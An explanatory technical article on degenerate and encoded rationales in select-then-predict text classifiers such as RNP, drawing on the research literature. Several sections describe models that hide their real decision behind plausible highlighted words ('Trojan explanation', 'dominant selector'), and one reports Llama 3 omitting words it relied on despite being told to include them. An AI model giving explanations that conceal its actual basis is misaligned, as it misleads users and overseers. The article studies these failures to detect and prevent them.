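# Diagnosing degenerate rationales in self-explaining text classifiers

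## How a select-then-predict text classifier works

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" or "negative" for a product review. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and inspecting their internals reveals little about which words led to the label. To avoid this problem, a select-then-predict classifier first picks a few words from the text, then predicts the label from those words alone. It shows the user these words, called the rationale, as the basis of the prediction.

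*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the design with fields such as medicine in mind, where people need to be able to check the basis for a decision. Later papers call the model RNP and use it as the standard baseline. RNP and its variants are still among the main approaches to explaining text classifiers, according to *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The design has a well-documented failure called degeneration, in which the selected words signal the label without containing the evidence for it.

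### One review, two components

This section uses a beer review printed in *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) as its example. The reviewer describes the beer under abbreviated headings, such as "a -" for appearance, "s -" for smell and "t -" for taste. Under smell, the reviewer writes "stale cereal grains dominate", with hardly any other notes. The classifier must decide whether the reviewer's opinion of the aroma is positive or negative. The correct answer is negative, and most people would give the stale cereal grains as the reason. The review also complains about the foam and concedes that the beer is drinkable, but neither remark is about the aroma.

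The model receives the review as a sequence of tokens (words and punctuation marks), X = [x₁, …, x_l], where each token is a vector of numbers and l is the length of the text. One component, the generator, reads the whole of X and computes for every token a probability of selecting it. Drawing a yes or a no from each probability gives a binary mask M = [m₁, …, m_l] of ones and zeros. The rationale is then

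Z = M ⊙ X = [m₁x₁, …, m_l x_l],

where ⊙ means multiplication position by position. A token with a one in the mask passes through unchanged, while a token with a zero turns into a vector of zeros. The leftover words, (1 − M) ⊙ X, form the complement. The other component, the predictor, takes Z as its only input and outputs a probability for each label.

Seven tokens from the start of the smell passage are "s", "-", "stale", "cereal", "grains", "dominate" and the full stop. The mask 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 selects the rationale "stale cereal grains dominate" and leaves the heading "s -" and the full stop in the complement. Zeros replace the dropped tokens, so Z contains both the selected words and their positions.

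### What training rewards

Nobody tells the generator which words to pick. The training data contain reviews and labels, and both components adjust their parameters to lower one shared cost:

minimise Σ [ H(Y, pred(M ⊙ X)) + Ω(M) ], summed over the training reviews.

Here Y is the correct label, pred(M ⊙ X) is the predictor's output, and H is the cross-entropy, which for a single review is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor assigns to the correct label. If the predictor assigns 0.9 to "negative" for the stale beer, H is about 0.11; if it assigns 0.5, H is about 0.69. Lei and colleagues used squared error instead because their model predicted star ratings, but the later work on classification uses cross-entropy.

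Most of this literature relies on an information-theoretic interpretation of cross-entropy. The mutual information between label and rationale is I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y. H(Y) depends only on the data, and the lowest cross-entropy any predictor can reach is H(Y|Z). Minimising the first term of the objective therefore means searching for the selection most informative about the label. "Informative" is meant in a purely statistical sense, so anything in Z from which a predictor can recover Y counts, whether or not a person would call it a reason.

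The second term, Ω(M), keeps the rationale short and readable. In the form that *FR* and most recent papers use, it is

Ω(M) = λ₁ | ‖M‖₁ / l − α | + λ₂ Σ | mₜ − mₜ₋₁ |.

‖M‖₁ is the number of selected tokens and α is the share of the text that the researcher wants selected, so the first part penalizes deviation from that share in either direction. The second part counts the switches between selected and unselected tokens. Selecting "Stale cereal grains dominate" produces two switches, one at each end. Selecting only "stale", "grains" and the full stop from the same seven tokens produces five. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two parts matter relative to accuracy. The length part of the original RNP has no target share and penalizes every selected word equally. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) instead sets upper limits on the number of selected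 words and the number of switches.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which nudges each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires a loss that changes smoothly, but a mask entry jumps from zero to one, which makes a select-then-predict model difficult to train this way. Trying every mask is also infeasible, since a 145-word review has 2¹⁴⁵ possible masks, more than 10⁴³.

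Lei and colleagues dealt with this by sampling. For each review, they draw a few masks from the generator, run the predictor on each, and compute the cost. They estimate the generator's gradient as the average of cost(M) × ∇ log p(M|X), where p(M|X) is the probability that the generator assigns to mask M. Gradient descent then makes higher-cost masks less probable relative to lower-cost ones. The method comes from reinforcement learning, where it is called policy gradient or REINFORCE. It works, but Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that the estimates can vary a lot from sample to sample because there are so many possible rationales.

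The usual replacement is the Gumbel-softmax trick, which adds random noise to the scores for "select" and "leave out" and approximates the hard choice between them with a steep but smooth function. The predictor's errors can then be backpropagated to the generator. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) adopted the trick in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* for its fast and stable convergence, and most later papers have done the same. With either method, the generator's only feedback on a selection, apart from the penalty for length and switches, is how well the current predictor did with it.

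### The guarantee of exclusion

The design is appealing because multiplying unselected input by zero guarantees that it contributes nothing to the prediction. If the mask drops the reviewer's remarks about taste, for example, the predictor cannot use them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues call this property "certification of exclusion" in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021).

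Other methods don't offer as firm a guarantee. Many networks contain attention weights, numbers that set how much each token counts when the network combines them. The heavily weighted tokens are not a reliable explanation, because a token with a low weight can still change the prediction significantly, as Yu and colleagues note, and quite different sets of weights can produce the same prediction. After-the-fact attribution leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a separate procedure to score how much each word mattered. Those scores can look sensible even when they are wrong about the classifier.

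A user who disputes a select-then-predict model's decision can in principle say whether the model ignored a passage it should have used or drew the wrong conclusion from the right passage. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) list this among the uses of highlighted words, along with sorting a model's errors into the same two kinds for debugging. They also report that researchers had come to accept a highlight as faithful if the highlighted text was provably the predictor's only input.

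This guarantee covers only what the predictor receives, not how the predictor uses it. The generator has read the entire review, and any word in the review can influence which tokens are selected. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a highlight can pass the accepted test and still be useless to the person looking at it.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which evaluations often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

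An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Suppose a classifier labels the stale beer negative because of the word "watery" in the taste section, and a second program then displays "stale cereal grains dominate" as the explanation. That explanation is plausible, but it isn't why the classifier chose the label. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

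They recommend against using human judgement to measure faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also recommend testing any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable", even if the model is built to explain itself.

### The reviews and the human-marked words

Nearly all research on these models uses the same two collections of reviews. The larger is BeerAdvocate, with about 1.5 million reviews averaging 145 words. Reviewers rate appearance, smell (later papers say aroma), palate and taste separately, and give an overall score. Lei and colleagues measured an average correlation of 63.5% between the ratings for pairs of aspects. This makes rationales harder to study, because a model can predict the aroma rating quite well from remarks about the taste. For each aspect, they therefore selected 80,000 to 90,000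 reviews in which its rating was hard to predict from the others. They left out taste because its rating was still too closely tied to the overall score.

Classification papers turn the ratings into two labels and drop the middling reviews, which makes it harder for the model to select the right words. Yu and colleagues retrained RNP on appearance with about 10% of the words selected, and found that 90.1% of those words fell in the right sentences when the model predicted ratings, compared with 86.1% when it predicted a binary label.

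The second collection consists of hotel reviews, with separate ratings for location, service and cleanliness.

Both come with a small test set in which people have marked the text relevant to each aspect. Three scores compare the model's selection with these marks. Precision is the share of selected tokens that people also marked, recall is the share of marked tokens that the model selected, and rationale F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R). Suppose people had marked the 17 tokens that follow the heading in the smell passage. A later model in the *FR* paper selected ten of them and nothing else, which would give a precision of 100%, a recall of 59% and an F1 of 74%. F1 measures plausibility because it compares the model's selection with what people marked.

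RNP looked very good at first. For the appearance aspect of the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues reported a precision of 96% with 14% of the words selected, against 81% for a model based on attention weights. But the human marks in the beer data cover whole sentences, so a comma in the right sentence counts as a hit. Precision alone also does not penalise a model for leaving out the rest of the sentence. RNP's results look worse when recall is included. The table gives the RNP figures that Liu and colleagues report in *FR*, with the share of words selected set close to the share marked by humans.

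| Aspect | Training reviews | Marked reviews (positive / negative) | Tokens marked | RNP accuracy | RNP rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 33,782 | 923 / 13 | 18.5% | 84.0% | 72.3% |
| Beer: aroma | 30,338 | 848 / 29 | 15.6% | 85.2% | 58.1% |
| Beer: palate | 27,304 | 785 / 20 | 12.4% | 90.0% | 65.5% |
| Hotel: location | 14,472 | 104 / 96 | 8.5% | 97.5% | 47.1% |
| Hotel: service | 101,484 | 101 / 99 | 11.5% | 97.5% | 33.5% |
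| Hotel: cleanliness | 150,098 | 99 / 101 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 31.6% |

The annotated beer reviews are almost all favourable, so the beer scores provide very little evidence about rationales for negative labels. The hotel sets are balanced, and they have the highest accuracy and the lowest agreement with people.

### A hyphen for a rationale

The gap between accuracy and agreement with human rationales can be much wider. When Liu and colleagues gave RNP networks with three layers instead of one, it classified hotel cleanliness with 97.0% accuracy but had a rationale F1 of only 9.4%. The model selected 9.8% of the tokens and people had marked 8.9%, so selecting the same number of tokens at random would have given an F1 of about 9.3%. The F1 score does not show what the model selected instead. It might have selected complaints about the service, which tend to accompany complaints about dirt, or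 nothing meaningful.

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) give an example of the second kind, in which RNP correctly classified a favourable review of a beer's appearance from a single full stop. They describe the example as cherry-picked, but *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reports that RNP fails significantly more often when built on BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, than when built on older recurrent networks.

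RNP also classified the review of the stale beer correctly, as negative. Its rationale was "-".

The hyphen largely meets the model's own standards. The predictor received only that token, so the guarantee of exclusion holds. One token is within any cap on length, and selecting it requires two switches, the same as "stale cereal grains dominate". If the penalty sets a target share of, say, 15%, a lone hyphen falls short and is penalised, but a correct prediction can outweigh the penalty. However, the hyphen has no connection with the smell of the beer. This reviewer typed one after every heading, and favourable reviews in the same collection have them too.

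## What makes a rationale degenerate

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* explains degeneration with a toy example. Every text has the label 0 or 1, and the full text determines which. The generator selects only the first word when the label is 0 and only the last word when the label is 1. The predictor receives that word and its position, so it can ignore the word and predict the label perfectly from the position.

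Suppose the texts are beer reviews that all open with the heading "a" and end with a full stop, and the rationale is "a" for every unfavourable review and "." for every favourable one. Both tokens occur in every review, and neither describes the quality of the beer.

### Short and sufficient

Lei and colleagues set two requirements for a rationale. People should be able to interpret the words, and the words should suffice for nearly the same prediction as the full text. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* writes the sufficiency requirement as

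P(Y | Z) = P(Y | X),

so that the rationale predicts the label exactly as well as the full text does. The toy rationale is perfectly sufficient, and a single word is as short as a rationale can be. It does violate the requirement that people be able to interpret the words, but no term in the training cost measures that.

If the two labels are equally common, the toy rationale carries one bit of information about the label, the most any rationale could carry. All of it comes from the generator's choice, since knowing only that a review begins with "a" gives no information about the label.

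Such a code works only if the generator can guess the label from the full text. The paper calls the information in such codes trivial, giving punctuation and position as examples. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a variant in which the generator selects one comma for label 0 and one full stop for label 1, so the predictor needs only that token. Its analysis also suggests that a comma is trivial because nearly every review contains one, so a generator working on reviews of the opposite class could select the same token. That generator would have a harder time finding "lovely floral nose" in a review that criticizes the smell.

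To exclude these codes, *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a condition on the complement, known as comprehensiveness:

H(Y | complement) ≥ H(Y | Z) + h,

where h is a fixed margin. The complement has to leave more uncertainty about the label than the rationale does. The toy rationale fails, because almost all the evidence is still in the complement.

This condition catches the toy case, but the definition of degeneration still depends on someone's judgement of what is trivial. A full stop is clearly trivial, but the word "yellow" is harder to classify if the task is to judge a beer's appearance.

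### Information in the fact of selection

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that does not mention punctuation, position or human judgement. Let v be a set of positions in the text, and let x_v be the words at those positions, whether or not the generator selected them. Let E_v equal 1 if the generator selected exactly the positions in v, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who sees a rationale with the words a at positions v learns both that x_v = a and that E_v = 1.

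The rationale encodes the label if the second fact matters once the first is known. Formally, there must be a set of rationales, occurring with more than zero probability, for which Y depends on E_v given x_v = a. For those rationales,

P(Y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(Y | x_v = a, E_v = 0).

In the toy case, v is the first position and a is the word "a". Half of all reviews that begin with "a" are unfavourable, and the generator selects the first word in only the unfavourable ones, and in all of them.

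Puli and colleagues prove that encoding requires two things. The words at v must not determine whether the generator selects v, and the label's distribution must depend on whether it does. A generator that always selects the first ten words fails the first requirement because its selection never varies. A generator that flips a coin to choose between the opening and closing sentences fails the second because the coin flip is unrelated to the label. Neither generator encodes, though both are likely to produce very poor rationales, because the definition tests for hidden information rather than quality.

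If a rationale does not encode, the selected words predict the label exactly as well as the whole rationale does. Puli and colleagues call this property "what you see is what you get". A user can then take the words at face value without wondering why the generator chose them.

The definition applies to a generator's behaviour over many texts. Whether the hyphen selected from the review of the stale beer is a code depends on how often the generator selected the hyphen in favourable and unfavourable reviews that have one in the same place. This comparison is difficult for longer rationales, because hardly any two reviews have the same ten words in the same positions. Scores based on the definition therefore need a trained model to estimate the probabilities.

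### Position, prediction and hidden control

Puli and colleagues distinguish three kinds of encoding. The toy case is position-based, because the position of the selected word reveals the label. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) report an extreme example in *Have We Learned to Explain?* They trained L2X, a model with a jointly trained generator and predictor, to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and it identified the digits with 96.0% accuracy. One pixel contains very little information about which digit was written, but the generator had seen the whole image and could encode the digit in the pixel's location.

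Jethani and colleagues also prove that the best solution selects at most one feature if the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and each additional feature is penalized. A 145-word review has 145 possible one-word masks, more than enough to encode the two labels of a sentiment classifier. If the label is uncertain, different masks can stand for different probabilities. The result does not directly apply to a penalty with a target share, but such a penalty still leaves a huge number of masks of the right length.

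Prediction-based encoding is harder to spot because the selected words look relevant. Puli and colleagues imagine film reviews that also mention the writer's day. The table shows four such reviews and the words a hypothetical generator selects from each.

| Review | Opinion of the film | Selected words |
|---|---|---|
| My day was terrible, but the movie was good. | positive | good |
| My day was terrible, but the movie was not great. | negative | terrible |
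| The movie was terrible, but the day was not great. | negative | terrible |
| The movie was not great, but the day was not great. | negative | not great |

In the second review, the generator reads "not great" as the verdict on the film but selects "terrible", which is generally a stronger sign of a bad review. Suppose the four reviews are equally common. "Terrible" is the fourth word in three of them, two of which are negative. The generator selects it only in negative reviews. The rationale encodes because this selection raises the probability of a negative label from two thirds to one.

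The third review has the same rationale, and there it is correct. Someone who saw only the word "terrible" in fourth position could not distinguish the two cases. Human annotators would object to the second selection, but both would pass an evaluation in which people judged only whether the word sounded negative.

In the remaining kind, which Puli and colleagues call marginal encoding, one input determines which other input matters. Their text example is a review such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed either by "that is it" or by "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The movie is "hollow" with the first ending and "resplendent" with the second. A generator that selects only the correct adjective has used the ending to find it but leaves the ending out of the rationale.

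Suppose that both endings are equally common and that each adjective is favourable half the time. If the fourth word is "resplendent", the film gets a good review in 75% of cases, because the review is always good with the reversed ending and good half the time without it. If the generator selected "resplendent", the film gets a good review in 100% of cases. Puli and colleagues observed this pattern when they asked Llama 3, a language model made by Meta, to classify such reviews and pick out the important words. On more than 70% of the data, it gave the adjective that described the film but omitted the sentence that determined which adjective that was, even though the prompt had told it to include every word it relied on.

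Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, means that a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A rationale that includes the right image but leaves out the troponin level doesn't show why the model chose that image. Jethani and colleagues prove that, when each selected feature is penalized, the preferred solution leaves out control inputs like troponin, which determine which other inputs to use.

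The adjective and the heart scan are real evidence, so these rationales are not degenerate in the sense of *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. Encoding is the broader term, covering both punctuation codes and rationales that show relevant words but leave out something needed to understand their relevance.

### Failures that look similar

A spurious correlation exists in the data before the generator selects a rationale. For example, if beers that smell stale also tend to taste watery, the word "watery" predicts a bad aroma rating even though it is not a reason for one. A generator that selects "watery" because of this correlation is not necessarily encoding the label in its selection, since the word predicts the label whether or not it is selected.

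In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues separate spurious correlations already in the dataset from ones the generator adds. They call a pattern T trivial if P(Y | T) = P(Y), meaning that its presence in the original data is unrelated to the label. Given a generator g, however, P(Y | T, g) can differ from P(Y). If the generator selects full stops mostly from favourable reviews, a selected full stop predicts a favourable label. This can happen even in a dataset without spurious correlations, so cleaning the data doesn't prevent it.

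In a supporting experiment on the aroma reviews, Liu and colleagues trained a generator only to select about 10% of the text, with no reward for accuracy, and then trained a predictor on these essentially random fragments. The predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A different predictor, trained on full reviews, scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so the researchers concluded that the fragments contained very little sentiment.

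This gap may have other causes. A predictor trained on full reviews has never seen input that is mostly zeros, so its output on such input may be unreliable. The predictor trained on fragments also generalised poorly to the validation reviews, which suggests that it had partly memorised the training set. The experiment shows that a predictor can fit almost any fragments it receives. It is weaker evidence that the generator had added a correlation, since nothing rewarded the generator for doing so.

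A selection can also be poor without being degenerate. If a generator always selects the opening sentence, the predictor has only that sentence to work with, so accuracy will probably drop, whereas degenerate rationales can leave accuracy high. Joint training can get stuck on a poor selection like this, a problem known as interlocking.

Disagreement with annotators may not be a failure. In the stale beer review, the word "stale" is a good reason to call the aroma negative. But if people had marked 17 tokens in the smell passage, a model that selected only "stale" would have a rationale F1 of 11%, hardly better than the three-layer RNP's near-random score on hotel cleanliness.

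Jacovi and Goldberg argue that when rationales act as codes for the label, making them more plausible is the wrong remedy. Users want to understand the model's decision, but training for plausibility rewards the model for justifying it, even when the decision is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this an ethical problem as well as a technical one.

### Three hard cases

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* includes an experiment meant to show that RNP degenerates. It used only the sentences about a beer's appearance, and penalised rationales with more than three separate pieces or more than 20% of the words. A classifier that read the full text was 82.3% accurate on the development set, while RNP reached 76.4%. RNP tended to select colour words. For example, it selected "dark-brown/black color" from a favourable review that also mentioned a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing".

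The paper interprets this as a sign of degeneration. Most descriptions of appearance start with the colour, so nearly every review contains a colour word. The generator could divide the colours into two groups and use one for each label. This code might fit the training reviews but fail on new ones, which would explain the drop in accuracy. A version of the model that also penalised leaving evidence in the complement reached 80.4% and selected "huge tan" and "thick lacing" from the same review.

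Other explanations also fit these results. Reviewers may prefer dark beers, in which case colour is a real but possibly spurious predictor. Or the generator may have converged on colour words early in training, and the predictor learned to use what information they carried, which would make the rationale poor but not degenerate. Either would also lower accuracy. The classes were not balanced, so part of the 76.4% could come from guessing the more common label.

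Under the definition by Puli and colleagues, the colour words are at least partly a code if the generator's selection of them adds information about the label beyond the words themselves. This would be true of "yellow" if, for example, 40% of all reviews with the word in a certain position were favourable, but only 10% of those in which the generator selected it there. If both figures were 40%, the selection would add nothing. The result could differ between colours. RNP's rationale for an unfavourable review in the same experiment was "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no", which mixes apparent evidence with possible code.

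Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate another difficult case with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." They suppose that "Iran" is more strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases like "not disappointed". The generator has learned from human-marked rationales, in which people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. It therefore infers a negative label from "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor.

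This involves both a spurious correlation, which affects the generator's hidden decision, and an encoding, which conceals it. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the prediction, although neither word appears in the rationale. A developer who saw only "disappointed" would conclude that the model had misread an ambiguous word, and would try to fix the wrong problem. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector, because the generator makes the decision and steers the predictor towards it. They use "Trojan explanation" for codes that carry information in a form the user would not expect, such as the shape of the mask or the number of commas.

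In the last case, the rationale is a sentence about the wrong aspect. For example, a model predicts the aroma rating but selects "thin and watery" from the remarks on taste. If the generator selects the taste sentence in every review, the model is relying on the correlation between the two ratings. The rationale shows this accurately, so a user can see the problem. If the generator instead reads the smell passage first and selects the taste sentence only when it points to the same label, the selection itself adds information and the rationale encodes. The highlighted sentence is the same either way. The first problem calls for different training data, but the second would persist even if the taste and aroma ratings in the data were unrelated.

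### The unexplained generator

Several of these failures arise because the generator can choose a label itself before it selects the rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "select, then predict" can turn into "predict, select, predict". The real decision is then made in the hidden first step, and may depend on words that the predictor is guaranteed not to see.

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) construct an example of a degenerate rationale in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*. They start with a black-box classifier that reads the full text. A selector then picks the first word if the classifier's output is positive and the first two words if it is negative. Finally, they train a predictor to recover the classifier's output from the selected words. The system should be as accurate as the black box, but understanding it requires understanding the black box.

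They then disguise the code by having the selector pick the three most positive words in the text if the hidden classifier's output is positive, and the three most negative words if it is negative. A single neural network can learn to imitate the classifier and selector together, so the system looks like a normal generator and predictor. Most people would find the rationales sensible. But when a review contains both praise and complaints, which of them the rationale shows depends on a decision the user cannot inspect.

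Zheng and colleagues conclude that the generator itself must be understandable. They compare a rationale to the internal features an image classifier computes just before its final step. These features are often meaningful, but people don't accept them as an explanation because the network that produces them is a black box. If the generator and predictor are both black boxes, it is unclear which part of the model is interpretable.

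There is some evidence that masks carry label information in practice. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to guess a model's decision from the mask alone, without any words. For RNP, the network was right 69% of the time on IMDB film reviews, against 50% for guessing, and 41% of the time on a news dataset with four topics, against 25%. The effect was smaller for FRESH, the model of Jain and colleagues that trains its two parts separately, with scores of 54% on the film reviews and 35% on the news. On Evidence Inference, a dataset of clinical trial reports with three labels, the network scored 33.5% from RNP's masks, about the same as chance.

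As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this does not prove that the predictor used the mask. A mask can also differ between labels for harmless reasons. If complaints take more words than praise, negative reviews will have longer rationales, but Puli and colleagues' definition does not count this as encoding, because the words themselves already reveal the complaint.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether people can predict what a generator will do. They trained two rationale models on short film reviews and replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". Judges found that 91 of 100 sampled replacements preserved the sentiment, and that the same rationale was still adequate in all 91. Among replacements that left the model's prediction unchanged, the rationale changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for the other. In the less stable model, more than 70% of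 the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students with machine-learning experience tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences and got 45 of 80 right, compared with 40 expected from guessing. These results show that the generators are erratic and hard to predict, but an erratic generator does not necessarily encode the label.

One reply to the objection is that users may not need to understand the generator. Puli and colleagues distinguish explaining the data from explaining a model, and Liu and colleagues describe RNP as a method for explaining how text relates to labels, regardless of the model. For that purpose, the selected words only need to predict the label by themselves. A rationale that does not encode has no hidden label information, even if it is unclear why the generator selected it.

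This reply does not work if the user wants to know why the model made its decision. Zheng and colleagues point out that a selector can output all the evidence and still include the original cue of one or two opening words. The unselected words then contain little evidence, so the comprehensiveness condition holds. If the displayed evidence determines the label, knowing which words were selected adds no information about the label, so the rationale does not encode it either. Yet the predictor might use only the cue. The rationale would then correctly show which words in the review indicate its label but mislead the user about how the predictor used them.

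Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the model predicts from the full text first. A selector then finds words from which the same predictor reaches the same decision, and the system verifies that it does. Because the decision comes first, the selector can no longer influence it. Zheng and colleagues object that the rationale should come before the prediction, and they warn that a predictor may behave arbitrarily on text with most of its words masked. Jacovi and Goldberg try to reduce that risk by also training the predictor on randomly masked texts.

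Predicting first also removes the guarantee that text outside the rationale had no effect on the label. If "watery" in the taste section were the real reason for the stale beer's negative label, "stale cereal grains dominate" might still pass verification, since the classifier would probably give the same label from those words alone. Jacovi and Goldberg claim only that the highlighted text supports the decision, not that it contains everything the decision depended on.

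*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) partly closes this gap with a single model that classifies the full text and scores how much each word supports each class. During training, the model also processes two copies of the text, one with only the high-scoring words and one without them. The training loss rises if the correct class is hard to recognise from the first copy or still easy to recognise from the second. This loss trains only the word scoring, so the rationale cannot determine the classification. If "watery" remained in the second copy and still produced a confident negative label, training would push the model to include it in the rationale. Brinner and Zarrieß say that this avoids the dominant selector completely. But the classifier always processes the whole review, so a word outside the rationale can still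 affect the result.

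## Why joint training produces degenerate rationales

In a select-then-predict model, the predictor learns only from the words that the generator selects, and the generator learns what to select mainly from the predictor's errors. If the two components adapt to each other too early, training can get stuck on words that carry little information about the label. Even when optimization succeeds, the generator can learn a code that signals the label through its choice of words, because doing so lowers the loss.

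### A trap with two sentences

Yu and colleagues explain interlocking with a text of two sentences. Sentence 1 predicts the label better, so the generator should always select it. But suppose the generator starts out selecting only sentence 2, and the predictor has trained only on that sentence. The predictor then does fairly well on sentence 2 and badly on sentence 1. Selecting sentence 1 would raise the loss, so the generator keeps selecting sentence 2, and the predictor becomes even more specialised in it.

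The paper illustrates this with invented losses:

| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator selects sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Generator selects sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

A model in the bottom right cell is stuck at a loss of 2. If only the generator switches to sentence 1, the loss rises to 10, and if only the predictor switches, it rises to 20. Both would have to switch together to reach the best loss, 1. Game theorists call a state in which neither player gains by changing alone a Nash equilibrium. This table has two, the one with a loss of 2 and the better one with a loss of 1.

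A real generator selects with probabilities. If p is the probability of selecting sentence 1, the average loss is 20 − 19p with the first predictor and 2 + 8p with the second. The best achievable loss is the smaller of the two:

L*(p) = min(20 − 19p, 2 + 8p).

This loss is 2 at p = 0, rises to about 7.3 at p = 2/3, where the two lines cross, and falls to 1 at p = 1. From any starting point below 2/3, reducing the loss moves p toward 0, where the generator always chooses the worse sentence. This happens even if the generator starts by choosing at random, because at p = 1/2 the average loss is 6 for a predictor fitted to sentence 2 and 10.5 for one fitted to sentence 1.

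Yu and colleagues prove that the best achievable loss is concave in the generator's selection probabilities, π, which means that a straight line between two points on the curve never passes above it. For a predictor with fixed parameters θ, the average loss L(π, θ) is linear in π, because it weights the loss for each possible selection by the probability of that selection. The best achievable loss, L*(π) = min over θ of L(π, θ), is a minimum of linear functions and therefore concave. As a result, one predictor fitted to a mixture of two selection policies does no better on average than two predictors, each fitted to one policy.

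A concave function has its low points at the edges, where the generator makes a definite choice for each text, so the best solution and any traps are both found there. The theorem allows traps but doesn't guarantee them. If a single predictor could handle both sentences as well as the two specialists do, the curve in the example would be a straight line from 2 down to 1, which is concave but has no trap. Whether a trap forms therefore depends largely on how well the predictor handles text that the generator has rarely selected.

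Signs of interlocking appear in ordinary training. When Yu and colleagues trained RNP on aroma or palate, it selected remarks about the beer overall in more than 20% of reviews during the first seven epochs (passes through the training data). On palate, it also selected remarks about aroma in more than 20% of reviews during the first six. They saw no severe interlocking on appearance. Their repair, A2R, raised rationale F1 from 65.9% to 70.0% on aroma and from 51.0% to 58.0% on palate, but made almost no difference on appearance. A2R therefore helped where RNP's early selections had gone wrong, as the theory predicts. However, the share of reviews with these wrong selections later fell, so RNP seems to have partly recovered without the repair.

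Interlocking alone produces a poor selection. A remark about the beer overall is still evidence about its aroma, though weak, and the predictor may be using the remark's ordinary meaning. The poor selection also gives the model a higher loss, 2 instead of 1 in the example.

### What soft attention avoids and gives up

With soft attention, the predictor receives every sentence multiplied by a weight. It still learns from sentences with low weights, so training can detect that a higher weight would help.

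Hard selection and soft attention average at different points. With hard selection, the predictor makes a separate prediction for each possible selection, and training averages the losses. With soft attention, the model blends the inputs first and makes one prediction from the blend. Yu and colleagues prove that the best achievable loss with soft attention is convex, or bowl-shaped, under certain conditions. The main condition is that the loss must curve upwards strongly enough, as the attention weights change, to outweigh the extra loss from using a predictor fitted to slightly different weights.

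They concede that some of these conditions may be impossible to verify in practice, and add a proof for the special case where the predictor reaches the lowest possible loss and no two words have vectors pointing in the same direction. The predictor can then recognise every word by the direction of its vector, however small the weight.

This special case also shows that, under soft attention, the predictor can do as well as it would with the full text as long as every word has some weight, whether the weight of "stale" is 0.9 or 0.01. The weights therefore don't show which words the predictor used, and there is no longer a guarantee that any word was excluded. In the paper's two-sentence illustration, the loss is lowest when the less informative sentence has the larger weight.

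Sparse attention sets many weights to exactly zero. According to Yu and colleagues, this brings the trap back because the predictor learns too little about the sentences with zero weight. Convexity doesn't guarantee success either. After they deliberately trained the predictor on the wrong sentence for 20 epochs, even a purely soft model failed on palate, possibly because the gradients had become too small.

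### A fast predictor and a slow generator

Interlocking depends partly on timing. An untrained generator selects roughly at random, and Brinner and Zarrieß describe how a predictor that adapts too quickly to this noise can lead training to a degenerate solution.

Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, attribute the difference in speed to the mask. Gradient descent changes the predictor's parameters smoothly, but the mask consists of zeros and ones, so a small change in the generator's parameters often leaves it unchanged. The predictor can then spend many steps fitting the same poor selection. Sampling the mask makes training possible, but in their view it only reduces the problem.

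In the *FR* paper, Liu and colleagues tested the effect of timing by training RNP on the aroma reviews. They varied the learning rates of the generator and predictor, which set the size of each training step, and kept all other settings the same. Rationale F1 was usually higher when the predictor had a lower learning rate than the generator, and was highest when the predictor's rate was about a fifth of the generator's.

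This supports the view that the predictor normally commits too soon, but the experiment used only one dataset. The slower predictor may have kept the model from selecting the wrong sentences, from using codes, or both, and F1 can't show which. Choosing the ratio by F1 also requires reviews with human-marked words.

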